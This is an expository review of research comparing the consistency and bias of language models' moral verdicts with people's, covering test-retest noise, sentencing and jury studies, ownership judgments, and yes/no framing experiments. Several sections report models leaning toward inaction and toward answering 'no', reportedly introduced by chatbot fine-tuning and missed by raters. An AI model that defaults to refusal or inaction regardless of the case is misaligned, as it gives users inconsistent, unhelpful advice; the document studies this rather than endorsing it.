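If we measure all disagreement in pairs, we can compare how often a model disagrees with itself and with other models. Across the four models, two runs of the same model differed on about 5.5% of posts on average, while two different models disagreed on 29%. Subtracting the first figure from the second, as with successive model versions, suggests that about 24 of the 29 points come from lasting differences between the models. For these moral verdicts too, the choice of judge mattered more than variation between repeated runs.

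*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compares models' agreement with themselves to people's agreement with one another, which are different measures. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each chose the better of two answers to the same task, 50 times for each of 29 tasks. About 86% of the choices matched the model's most common choice for that task. The paper compares this with 81% and 66% agreement among people in two earlier studies, and concludes that the models' consistency is comparable.

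But the 86% is the share of choices that match a majority, while the human figures are for agreement between two people. If the other 14% of choices all came from tasks on which the model was split evenly, two runs would disagree about 14% of the time. If they were spread equally across all tasks, two runs would disagree about 24% of the time. The tasks varied a great deal, so two runs of the same model agreed somewhere between 76% and 86% of the time.

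Even after the figure is converted, the comparison is between a model's agreement with itself and different people's agreement with each other. Yagubyan also reports that the two models agreed with each other on 76% of tasks, which looks closer to the human figures. But the 76% is based on each model's majority choice from 50 runs, which removes most of the occasion noise, while the human figures include it. The people also judged different material from the models.

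### Correlations and extreme averages

Psychologists often measure consistency with a test-retest correlation. They ask a group of people the same question twice and check whether those who gave the highest ratings the first time did so again. This doesn't work for a single model, because there is no group to rank. If we paired a model's first 100 runs on a question with its next 100, the pairs would be arbitrary and the correlation would be near zero, even if the ratings hardly varied. If they didn't vary at all, the correlation would be undefined.

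Researchers can correlate repeated ratings across cases for both models and people. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* describes ratings of how dominant people looked in photographs. The correlation between a rater's first and second ratings averaged 0.62, compared with 0.37 between different raters. Researchers could calculate the same figures for models, but they would have to use the same cases, because the correlation depends on how much a judge's typical ratings vary from case to case as well as on noise. For one judge, it is roughly the variance among those typical ratings, divided by that variance plus the occasion variance. If the occasion variance stays at 1, the judge is equally noisy throughout, but the correlation is 0.90 when the typical ratings have a variance of 9 and only 0.50 when they have a variance of 1.

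Extreme averages also make comparisons misleading, because the same influence moves a probability near 0% or 100% much less than one near 50%. If an irrelevant sentence divides the odds of the verdict "wrong" by 2.7, a person who started at 50% drops to 27%, but a model that started at 99% drops only to 97% and seems almost immune. The model is stable for anyone who needs only the verdict, but this may not last, since three such sentences would bring it down to 83%. Researchers should therefore report changes in odds as well as percentages, and include cases on which both people and models are undecided.

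Rating scales can also hide variation. In the physician experiment by Wu and Dreher, between 45% and 71% of each model's responses gave the highest rating on all three questions about whether the physician acted from duty. Gemini 2.5 Pro's combined duty rating did not vary in two of the four conditions. A model that keeps giving the highest rating may be judging consistently, or the scale may be too short to show how its judgments vary.

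### Memory, lapses and forced choices

*The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* (Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli, 2023) presents a way to estimate how much remembering earlier answers reduces the variation in people's ratings. Participants rated the beauty of 75 pictures, each with a person's name attached, and then rated them again. In a separate round, they saw only the names and rated the pictures from memory.

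The calculation treats a repeated rating as a combination of memory and a fresh look at the picture, each weighted by its precision. Precision is 1 divided by the variance, and the two precisions add up to the precision of the repeated rating. For example, if repeated ratings have a variance of 1 and ratings from memory have a variance of 5, the fresh look has a precision of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Without memory, the ratings would have had a variance of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25.

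Pombo and colleagues found that memory accounted for half of the measured variance when people rated a single picture repeatedly, but changed the variance by only about 10% when they rated nine or more. Moral verdicts may be harder to protect from memory, because "wrong" is easier to recall than a position on a slider, and good dilemmas are memorable. Researchers should therefore use many cases, wait between sessions, and test what people remember.

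People also get distracted, and they may have to choose one answer when they think two are reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) model these effects separately. Their model starts with the set of answers that each person would consider reasonable after reading carefully. Lapses of attention change some of those sets, and a forced choice then reduces each set to one answer.

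Suppose 40% of people think only "wrong" is a reasonable verdict, 20% think only "acceptable" is, and 40% think both are. If the people who think both are reasonable choose between them at random, 60% of all verdicts will be "wrong". A group in which 60% are sure of "wrong" and 40% of "acceptable" would give the same result. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without lapses, forced choices alone cannot reveal which verdicts people consider reasonable.

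Repeating the question would distinguish these two groups. The second group would never change its verdicts. In the first, the undecided 40% would change theirs half the time, so 20% of all pairs of answers would disagree. Those people have a steady view that the question has two reasonable answers, but their changes could be mistaken for occasion noise. The remedy is to let people select every answer they find reasonable, or to add an option such as "either answer is reasonable". Models should be given the same option. Without it, a model at temperature zero that assigns both answers almost equal probability may choose the same one every time and look certain.

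Models sometimes refuse or give an unusable answer, though they don't have lapses of attention in the human sense. Zhu excluded 30 of 210 responses because Haiku's verdicts were not in a readable form. Counting these as mistakes would raise the error rate from 4.7% to 18.3%. Researchers should count both the questions people skip and the ones models refuse, and report how much the results depend on them.

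Temperature has no human equivalent. In the models that Costa and colleagues tested, it affected repeat noise much more than the differences among characters, so an experimenter can get almost any amount of repeat noise from a model. Russo and colleagues tried temperatures of 0 and 1 and reported the results for 1 because they matched people better. That choice makes sense for imitating a crowd, but it can't show that models are naturally as varied as people. For a fair comparison, experimenters should run the model at the settings its users get and report other temperatures separately.

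### A design for both

A direct comparison of models and people could use 60 moral dilemmas, some with obvious answers and some that divide people, each in three wordings. Two people would first check that the wordings describe the same events. The models and human participants would then choose between "wrong", "acceptable" and "either answer is reasonable". A pilot with perhaps ten of the dilemmas would show whether to change the number of dilemmas or wordings.

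In the main experiment, 120 people would each judge 30 of the 60 dilemmas in random order, then judge the same 30 again two weeks later. The second time, each person would see 15 dilemmas in the same words and 15 in a different wording. Six models from different companies would judge all 60 dilemmas in all three wordings, at their default settings and with a fresh request each time. Each model would judge each wording five times on each of the two dates, for a total of 10,800 runs. The models would be tested on both dates because a provider might change a model in between, and so that people and models have the same interval.

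The main measure would be pairwise disagreement, calculated in three ways for people and models alike:

| The two answers come from | Disagreement reflects |
|---|---|
| The same judge and the same wording, on different dates | Occasion noise |
| The same judge and different wordings, on different dates | Occasion noise and wording effects |
| Different judges and the same wording | Occasion noise and lasting differences between judges |

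A model's figure in the first row should be compared with the figure for individual people, and the six models' figure in the third row with the figure for the group of people. Subtracting the first row from the third gives the lasting differences between judges, which include both level noise and stable pattern noise. Fitting the variance model to the same data would separate these two kinds of noise.

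After the second session, the researchers would show people each pair of verdicts that differed and ask which one they now stood by and whether they had found a new reason, so that a considered change of mind would not count as noise. The researchers would also ask people to recall some of their first verdicts, to estimate how much memory had helped them.

A model's rate of changed verdicts should be compared with the average rate for people, or with a range that allows for chance variation in each person's rate. Each of the 120 people supplies only 15 pairs of answers to the same wording, many fewer than the model. Someone with a 10% chance of changing each verdict would change none of the 15 about one time in five, and would look perfectly consistent. A count of how many people were less consistent than the model would therefore partly reflect chance.

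## Do models vary less than people?

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, measured how much 288 people, nearly all British, changed their moral judgments between two sessions six to eight days apart. In the first session, each person read six dilemmas in which causing one death would save five other people, and rated whether the character should do it. The scale ran from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"), with "Neither" at 4. In the second session, they rated the same dilemmas in the same order, but with the characters' names changed so that fewer people would recognise the stories.

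### One person, a week later

The table shows the results for each dilemma, including the test-retest correlation between the two weeks.

| Dilemma | Ratings that changed | Ratings that crossed the midpoint | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant | 30% | 8% | 0.61 |
| Footbridge | 48% | 10% | 0.72 |
| Baby | 51% | 12% | 0.74 |
| Shark | 55% | 16% | 0.62 |
| Expedition | 55% | 16% | 0.66 |
| Gas | 56% | 20% | 0.55 |
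| Average | 49% | 14% | 0.66 |

About half of the ratings changed, by an average of 1.9 points. One rating in seven crossed between "should" and "should not", which Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong call a reversal. Reversals averaged 3.6 points, more than half the length of the scale, so they were not mainly small moves from 3 to 5. Another 11% of ratings moved onto or off the midpoint.

The average squared change was about 2.6, and each of the two ratings contributes half of that variance. The occasion noise in one person's ratings of one dilemma therefore had a standard deviation of about 1.1 scale points from week to week.

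Dilemmas with fewer changes did not always have higher correlations. The usual version of the transplant dilemma, in which a surgeon could kill a healthy person and use the organs to save five patients, had the fewest changes but the second-lowest correlation. A likely reason is that most people firmly rejected the killing, so their ratings were close together and a few changes were enough to disturb the ranking.

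Most people contributed to the instability. Over the six dilemmas, 46% of participants reversed no ratings, 33% reversed one, 16% reversed two and about 5% reversed more. If everyone had been equally likely to reverse on each dilemma, about 41% would have reversed none, so people differed only slightly in how changeable they were. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong excluded 68 of the 356 people who came back for the second week because they failed a check on whether they were reading the instructions. The figures therefore describe fairly attentive people, and a less selective sample might have been noisier.

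According to Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, an earlier study by Helzer and colleagues (2017) asked people for yes-or-no verdicts on five dilemmas, then asked again at least eight days later. It also found a correlation of 0.66, but between each person's average answers in the two sessions. Averaging cancels some of the noise, so the individual verdicts were probably less stable than the 0.66 suggests.

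Measures that combine many moral questions into a score give similar results. The test-retest correlation was 0.44 for an interview that measures moral reasoning and 0.72 for a written test of the same kind. For the five scales of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks people how far they agree with general moral statements, it was 0.68 to 0.82 in one study and 0.46 to 0.75 in another. Psychologists conventionally treat 0.70 as adequate. Judgments about sacrificial dilemmas don't appear unusually unstable by comparison, although the delays and rating scales differed between studies.

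### Did people have reasons for changing?

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited the same people back for a third week to test whether they had changed their ratings for a reason, and analysed responses from 241 of them. They expected a change made for a reason to last. But people who had reversed their rating of a dilemma between the first and second weeks had 4.9 times the odds of reversing it again between the second and third.

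This is good evidence of noise, but it doesn't show that every change was temporary. In the second interval, 12% of all ratings crossed the midpoint. Together with the odds, this implies that roughly a third of the earlier reversals were followed by another, compared with about 9% of the ratings that hadn't reversed. The share of reversals followed by another would be zero if every reversal were permanent, and half if people answered at random with fixed probabilities, since the third answer would be as likely to match the first as the second. A third would fit a mixture in which about two thirds of reversals were noise and the rest lasted.

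The researchers also asked people whether they had changed their minds after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them. Only 16% said they had changed their minds about at least one dilemma. Those who said so and also reversed at least one rating made 19% of the reversals in the first interval, hardly more than their share of the sample. Either their reflection had little effect on their ratings, or people are poor judges of why their ratings change. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that the second possibility weakens the self-reports as evidence.

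The results of personality tests also didn't support the idea that people changed their ratings through reasoning. People who scored high on willingness to revise their beliefs were no more likely to reverse a rating. Enjoying hard thinking and resisting a tempting wrong answer had weak effects in opposite directions. Growing confidence can't explain much of the change, because it would have pushed ratings toward the ends of the scale. Among the changes that stayed on one side of the midpoint, 45% were toward the nearer end, about as many as chance would produce.

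Some of the changes may come from the survey rather than the person's moral view. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong take seriously the possibility that people hold stable views on real decisions but don't engage fully with implausible stories on a screen. Someone who is unsure whether their disapproval is a 5 or a 6 will also give different answers without wavering about the act. How much error is tolerable depends on the use. The researchers give the example of measuring wood to the nearest centimetre, which is good enough for a garden shed but not for a spaceship. A study that classifies people's ethical outlook from one dilemma would put about one person in seven into the opposite class if it tested them again a week later.

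Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants were laypeople. Professional philosophers might judge more consistently, but the two researchers cite experiments in which irrelevant features of a case influenced philosophers' moral judgments too.

### One person and one model

The human figure can be compared with results from earlier studies that reran models. Huang's dilemmas are the closest match because they are also about breaking a moral rule for the greater good. The Reddit figures are estimates of how often two runs disagree, based on van Nuenen and Sachdeva's three identical runs.

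| Judge | Material | Pairs of answers that differed |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six sacrificial dilemmas, a week apart | 14% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Huang's dilemmas, 3 to 14 days apart | 14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Huang's dilemmas, 4 weeks apart | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Huang's dilemmas, 2 weeks apart | 1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Reddit posts, reruns | 9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Reddit posts, reruns | 3% |

Most of these models changed their answers much less often than people did, but Luna changed its answers just as often. The human figure would probably be higher without the "Neither" option, since some of the 11% who moved onto or off the midpoint would have switched sides. On the other hand, people had a week to reconsider and models had no way to, so a few of the human changes were improvements rather than noise.

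The gap between models and people is narrower on fine rating scales. On the seven-point question in the kidney study by Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, the median model configuration gave its most common rating 63% of the time. If that share was the same for every version of the story, two of its ratings of the same version would match between 42% and 53% of the time, depending on how the other ratings were spread. People's two ratings of a sacrificial dilemma matched 51% of the time, near the upper end of that range.

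At a low temperature, models varied much less than people. At T = 0.1, the noisiest models that Costa and colleagues tested had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 5, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about 0.01. The human figure was 1.1 points on a scale from 1 to 7, which is about three times that of the noisiest models after adjusting for the longer scale. But users often get a higher temperature, and the questionnaire was about general moral principles, which may be easier to answer consistently than whether to kill one person to save five.

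### Differences between people

A study of criminal sentencing gives one of the clearest measurements of how much people's judgments differ. For *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981), interviewers visited 264 American federal judges in 1979 and asked them to sentence the offenders in 16 invented cases of bank robbery or fraud. Each case gave seven facts, such as the offender's age, criminal record and role in the crime. The main analysis covers 208 of the judges.

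Judges could combine prison, supervised time and a fine. The researchers divided the variance in each part of the sentence by its source:

| Source of variance | Whether to imprison | Prison time | Supervised time | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts of the case | 37% | 45% | 1% | 4% |
| Judge's overall severity | 10% | 21% | 55% | 38% |
| Combinations, mainly of judge and case | 53% | 34% | 44% | 58% |

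Less than half of the variance in prison time came from the facts of the case. Calculated from the published totals, level noise was about 2.7 years and pattern noise was about 3.4 years. Under the formula for system noise, these combine to about 4.3 years, compared with an average sentence of only seven years.

Judges differed over how much worse bank robbery is than fraud, and this was the largest single component of pattern noise, at 11.7% of the variance in prison time. They also disagreed about the purpose of punishment. In 12 of the 16 cases, no single goal, such as deterring others or reforming the offender, had majority support. Some of the variation listed as noise in the table is therefore disagreement about values that the judges might defend.

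Clancy and colleagues warn that short invented cases give only an indication of how much real sentences vary. Each judge sentenced each case only once, so the last row of the table includes some occasion noise. A system that used one model for all 16 offenders would have no level noise or stable pattern noise, even if the model's sentences changed from run to run.

In the table, the facts of the case explained 45% of the variance in prison time but only 4% of the variance in fines. Judges may have set small fines for people they were sending to prison for years, so the fine alone is a poor guide to their view of the case. Research on juries also found that it is hard to express a moral judgment as an amount of money.

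In American civil trials, juries can award punitive damages, which punish a defendant on top of compensating the victim. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997), in *Assessing Punitive Damages*, questioned 899 people eligible for jury service about cases of injury from dangerous products. People broadly agreed on how outrageous the conduct was and how severely to punish it, but their dollar awards were erratic. The researchers also combined individual answers into simulated juries, including all-white, all-female and all-poor ones, and these juries ranked the cases in much the same order.

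This agreement has limits. Sunstein and colleagues note that people agreed more about how to rank the cases than about how to rate them. Two people can rank every case in the same order while one rates them all higher, which is level noise. Comparing whole groups also hides differences among their members. The product cases may have been unusually easy to agree on, and the researchers left open whether the consensus would extend to sexual harassment or racial discrimination.

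Judging a case by itself added another source of variation. Without other cases for comparison, people tended to rate it near the middle of a bounded scale, and so distinguished less between minor and serious misconduct. This matters for models because they usually see one case per request, while people in experiments often see several in a row.

Dollar awards also depended strongly on the size of the defendant's firm and the harm to the victim, as Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) report in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, a more technical account of the research. Two jurors who agree about the defendant's conduct may therefore still differ over how much a large company must pay to be punished.

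Real juries have shown the same pattern. Harvard Law School's *Punitive Damages*, a summary of a later book on the research, describes two identical cases against BMW, argued in the same Alabama court before the same judge. One jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages and the other nothing. Experiments with more than 600 mock juries gave similar results.

### Models and people on the same legal cases

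The comparisons so far have used different cases for people and models. Three recent legal studies gave both the same material, but the studies measured different things.

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The six experiments collected about 50,000 decisions on cases where legal rules conflicted with a fair result for the people involved. The models showed "far less variability" than people. With only three models, the model decisions had to come mostly from repeated runs, while the human decisions came from different people. The abstract gives no figure for the size of the difference and does not mention asking any person the same question twice.

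How the models decide probably explains part of the result. When Katz and Zamir told the models to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, and when told to decide by justice, they disregarded the law. People weighed the two against each other, and they can disagree about how much weight each deserves. A judge who considers only the rule avoids that source of variation. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents had little effect on the models.

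In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models and 500 people for numbers, such as how many minutes a police traffic stop should take. About half of the people gave the amount they considered reasonable, and the others gave the amount they considered ideal. Each model answered each of 25 questions about reasonable amounts 20 times at a temperature of 1, and each person answered once. The researchers pooled the model answers, so the spread of those answers includes both differences between models and variation between runs.

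The spread of answers differed significantly between people and models on 20 of the 25 questions, usually because the models' answers were closer together. Most models, for example, said a landlord should give 24 hours' notice before entering a home. The researchers report a typical distance from the middle answer for 22 questions. It was smaller for models on 13, equal on four and larger on five.

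One of the largest exceptions was the reasonable number of days to detain an immigrant before deportation, where the typical distance from the middle answer was 60 days for models and 8 for people. But the middle answer was 90 days for models and 10 for people. Models therefore look far noisier in days but slightly less noisy when the distance is taken as a share of the middle answer, and neither measure is obviously the right one.

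Models can also agree because they get the answer right. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, hid a term from real contracts and asked readers to predict it. Laypeople were right about half the time, practising lawyers 59% of the time and models 88%. Differently trained models kept giving the same answer. Their accuracy made this almost unavoidable, since two models that are each right 88% of the time must agree at least 76% of the time. A moral dilemma has no hidden term to check answers against, so we can infer little from this result about how much models would agree on one.

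### Who owns the grass rabbit?

The most detailed comparison on moral or nearly moral questions concerns ownership. In *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 42 stories about disputable ownership and asked 108 people in China to divide 100 points among the possible owners. In one story, someone gives another person a bundle of wild grass, and the recipient spends a long time weaving it into a rabbit. They never discussed who would keep it. Twenty-four model configurations, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did the same task in August and September 2026. Each configuration answered each question five times, and each person answered once.

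On average, about 30 of the 100 points would have to move between claimants to make two people's answers identical, compared with 17 for two models. The figure for a person and a model was also about 30, so models resembled people about as much as people resembled one another, but they resembled other models more.

The researchers also used principal component analysis to find the main patterns in people's disagreements. One pattern might be a general tendency to favour makers over the people who supplied the materials. Eighteen patterns together accounted for 80% of the variance in people's answers. The models' answers varied less than people's on every one of these patterns, and in total their variance was 32.6% of the human variance.

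A variance ratio of 0.326 means that the models' standard deviation was about 57% of people's. Patterns taken from people's answers could miss ways in which only models disagree, but the comparison in points uses every answer in full and gives about the same ratio (17 divided by 30, or 57%). The choice of patterns therefore does not seem to have created the gap. The 17 points come from each model's average over five runs. When the researchers used individual runs instead, models were still significantly more alike than people.

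Xiao and colleagues then sorted the answers to each story by whether they formed one group, several distinct groups or no clear pattern.

| Pattern of answers | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| One shared judgment | 18 stories | 28 stories |
| Distinct groups | 14 stories | 5 stories |
| Scattered | 10 stories | 9 stories |

No story split both people and models into distinct groups. In a story about a couple's shared tent, some people divided the points almost equally between the partners, while others gave all 100 to the one who had bought it. The models gave the buyer 70 points, which fell between the two human groups. In another story, a wave washed away a piece of amber before the person who dug it out could pick it up. People mostly gave all 100 points to the person who found it later, but the models split into two groups, one giving the later finder 40 points and the other 70.

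The amber story also shows how dividing points can make models look more alike than they are. The two groups of models were only 30 points apart, yet they favoured different people and would have given opposite verdicts if each model had had to name one owner. Models generally divided ownership more evenly than people did, which kept their answers closer together whether or not they agreed about who had the better claim. The 32.6% therefore measures variation in points and doesn't show how often models would disagree in a forced choice.

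### Separating the two kinds of variation

Xiao and colleagues used the five runs to compare variation within and between models. Answers from different models were about 1.8 times as far apart as answers from the same model. Variance grows with the square of distance, so about 31% (1/1.8²) of the variance among the models' answers came from differences between runs, and the other 69% came from lasting differences between models.

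People answered each ownership question only once, so their variance can't be divided in the same way. To get a rough idea, suppose that their ownership judgments are as stable as the ratings of the six sacrificial dilemmas. A correlation of 0.66 between two weeks means that about 66% of the variance among people's ratings of a dilemma is lasting and 34% is occasion noise. If we set the total variance among people at 100, the estimates are:

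| Source of variance | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting differences between judges | 66 | 23 |
| Variation within one judge | 34 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 33 |

On this assumption, models have about a third of the human variance in both rows. But the second row depends heavily on the borrowed correlation. If people's ownership judgments correlated at 0.90 from one week to the next, their occasion noise would be only 10, the same as the models'. The lasting differences between people would then be 90, about four times as large as those between models.

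The evidence that models differ less from one another than people do is therefore stronger than the evidence that one model is steadier than one person. A direct test of the second claim would require both people and models to answer the same moral questions at least twice, and none of these studies reports doing that. Even the first claim depends on which people and models the researchers choose. In the ownership study, all the participants lived in one country and several of the models came from the same companies, so more varied groups of either might have disagreed more.

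## Can a stable moral verdict still be biased?

A model that returns the same verdict in every run has no occasion noise, but all of those verdicts may be wrong in the same direction. This bias is hard to measure because nobody can look up the right answer to a moral question. Researchers can still detect some of it by asking for the same decision in two ways and checking whether the answers agree.

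Suppose a team fires ten shots from each of two rifles at the same target, and the two rifles' shots form tight clusters a foot apart. Someone standing behind the target can't see the bull's-eye, but can tell that at least one of the rifles shoots off-centre.

### Two questions with one answer

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. The model can be asked "Do you leave the call to help?" or "Do you stay on the call rather than help?" Anyone who says no to one question should say yes to the other, but a model may say no to both.

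Suppose a model says no to leaving to help in 80% of runs and no to staying in 90%. It then recommends helping 20% of the time under the first wording and 90% under the second. With helping scored as 1 and staying as 0, the biases are −0.8 and −0.1 if helping is right, and +0.2 and +0.9 if staying is right. As long as one of the two answers is right, the size of the worse wording's bias is at least the gap between the two rates, here 0.7. Noise alone doesn't create a gap like this, because a model that tossed a coin every time would recommend helping about half the time under both wordings.

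A related test changes something that should make no difference, such as the labels on the options. Oh and Demberg found that replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' moral answers. They concluded that earlier findings about the models' moral preferences could not be upheld.

These tests depend on the two versions being equivalent. Someone who is undecided about an act can honestly say no both when asked whether they approve of it and when asked whether they oppose it. Moral theories also differ on what is irrelevant. Many people think that causing a harm is worse than allowing it, so a test that treats action and inaction as interchangeable relies on a moral assumption they reject.

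A judge can be consistently wrong, so passing the tests proves less than failing them. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026) makes a similar point about decisions in general.

### Doing nothing and saying no

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares models with people on questions of this kind. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes its four studies. In the first, 285 people from a representative American sample and four models responded to 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, which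 have all since been replaced.

In the moral dilemmas, the models favored inaction more strongly than people did. Psychologists call this omission bias. The models showed it whether or not acting would break a moral rule, so strict respect for rules can't explain it.

The same preference for doing nothing may explain why the models seemed more altruistic than people. According to 404 Media, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it meant acting or doing nothing. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing. On these figures, the models were more altruistic than people only when the altruistic option was to do nothing.

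For the second study, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas in logically equivalent ways and recruited 474 new participants. Unlike people, the models leaned toward answering "no", whichever course of action that implied. In the third study, the models showed the same lean in everyday conflicts adapted from r/AmItheAsshole. Reversing the question made a difference of 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the models.

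The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the cause of the biases. The version trained to be a chatbot had both biases, but the version without that training and Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments, had neither. Maier told Dolan that training on what the company and its users considered good chatbot behaviour had produced the biases. Nobody caught them, probably because a person who rates a single reply can't see that it contradicts the reply to the reversed question. The comparison covers only one family of models, though, and doesn't identify which part of the training was responsible.

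*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test of omission bias, with 218 scenarios. In one, you have hit a deer with your car, and a friend who knows how to kill it humanely is with you. In one version, the friend is waiting for your decision, and the question is whether you will have them kill the deer. In the other, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether you will stop them. Answering no to both leaves the deer suffering in the first version and lets it die in the second. The table shows the results for four of the eight models tested.

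| Model | No to both | Yes to both | Same outcome in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate of omission bias, but it often said yes to both questions, which made it less consistent than Llama 3.1 70B. A model that answered at random would, by chance, say no to both questions in a quarter of the scenarios and yes to both in another quarter. The difference between the first two columns is therefore better evidence that a model leans toward one answer than either column alone. By that measure, Gemma leans strongly toward "no" and Gemini leans toward "yes".

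The design can't separate a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no", since "no" always means doing nothing. The rates are also higher than they would be for typical dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which a model gave conflicting answers when answering from the viewpoints of five schools of ethics. On average, the eight models answered "no" to both questions about 30% of the time on these scenarios and 17% of the time on a random sample of the original pool.

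They also tried four instructions meant to reduce the bias. Asking models to reason step by step, or to state a moral principle before answering, lowered the average rate of double "no" answers but somewhat raised the rate of double "yes" answers. Asking them to argue against their own tentative answer, or to imagine the reversed question, made omission bias more common.

### Separating the word, the position and the verdict

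Huang tried to find out what a model favors when it leans toward "no". It could be the word "no", the place where "no" appears in the instructions, or rejecting whatever the question proposes. An ordinary test, which reverses the question and compares the answers, can't distinguish between these.

The experiment used 20 dilemmas about whether to break a moral rule for the greater good, nearly all taken unchanged from Cheung and colleagues' materials. Ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models answered them in 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Each of the 1.35 million trials was a fresh request at temperature 1. The main results cover 18 of the dilemmas, because some models refused to answer the other two.

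The basic unit is a flip pair, two questions that differ in one feature. One pair asks "Do you approve of this act?" and "Do you oppose this act?", where the act breaks the rule. Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses the act when "yes" endorses it, and p₋ the probability that it endorses the act when "no" does. Then:

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

Suppose a model says yes to "approve" in 30% of runs and no to "oppose" in 90%. Then p₊ is 0.3 and p₋ is 0.9, so z is 0.2 and b is −0.6. The model's stance, estimated by z, slightly favours the act. Its bias towards answering "yes" is measured by b, and the negative sign means that the bias is towards "no". Someone who asked only the first question would conclude that the model usually rejects the act, and someone who asked only the second would conclude that it nearly always endorses it.

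If a model's answers are consistent, p₊ and p₋ are equal and b is zero, however noisy the individual answers are. But z can still take any value from −1 to +1, and the formulas don't determine which value is morally right.

To separate the word from its position, Huang repeated each pair with the instruction "Answer ONLY with yes or no" changed to put "no" first. Suppose b is d₁ when "yes" comes first and d₂ when "no" does. A pull toward a word has the same sign in both orders, while a pull toward a position changes sign. Therefore:

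word effect = (d₁ + d₂)/2

position effect = (d₁ − d₂)/2

The two effects add up to d₁, the result of the ordinary test. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off, d₁ was −0.91, the sum of a word effect of −0.70 and a position effect of −0.21. The formulas imply that d₂ was about −0.49. Sonnet favored both the word "no" and whichever option came last, so the two effects reinforced each other when "no" came last and partly cancelled when it came first. These figures are less certain than they look, because only 43% of the planned sets of matched answers were complete and readable.

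The word "yes" still has a meaning, because it affirms what the question proposes. To separate that meaning from the word, Huang had models answer with letters, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no. The prompts varied which letter meant yes, which letter came first, and whether the question used "approve" or "oppose", giving eight combinations. Across all eight, each letter means yes half the time and comes first half the time, and affirming the question endorses the act half the time. A model with no preference for affirming should therefore affirm half of the questions, whatever its verdict on the act.

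With reasoning off, GPT-5.6-Luna affirmed about 71% of them. That is a score of +0.42 (95% confidence interval +0.27 to +0.58) on a scale from −1 (always rejecting) to +1 (always affirming). Huang calls this verdict attachment, and Luna's was the largest of any model tested.

| Model, reasoning off | Ordinary test | Word | Position | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
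| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

Luna therefore looked nearly unbiased on the ordinary test, possibly because two biases cancelled out. Answering "yes" both uses the word and affirms the question, and the ordinary test measures only the combined effect. If the effects add, a bias of about −0.45 against the word "yes" would nearly cancel a bias of +0.42 toward affirming. But the effects may not add, and Luna may favor affirming only when it has to translate its answer into a label. The bias toward affirming did not depend on the particular labels, since it was +0.38 with "1" and "2" and +0.39 with plus and minus signs.

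The result depended on how the question was reversed. Huang repeated the experiment with pairs of fully rewritten questions, each proposing one of the two courses of action, instead of changing only "approve" to "oppose". With letters as labels, Luna's verdict effect fell from +0.42 to +0.13, with a confidence interval that included zero. Its word effect, which had been near zero, became −0.29. For Haiku and Sonnet 4.5, the lean toward "no" became stronger with the rewritten questions. Both methods therefore found a lean toward "no" in the two Claude models, but Luna's large preference for affirming may be specific to questions about approving and opposing.

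Reasoning reduced some of these effects. Giving Sonnet 4.5 a reasoning budget moved its ordinary test result from −0.91 to about −0.21. At maximum reasoning, Sonnet 4.6 lost nearly all of its position effect but still favored one word. Luna's verdict effect fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22 as the reasoning setting rose. Its ordinary test result stayed between −0.07 and −0.09, so that test would not have shown the improvement.

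### Robust or just decided?

A model can also pass a test for bias because the dilemmas are too easy for it. Bias hardly moves probabilities that are already close to 0% or 100%, so the test can miss a bias that would change the model's answers on dilemmas where it is nearly undecided. This effect is called saturation.

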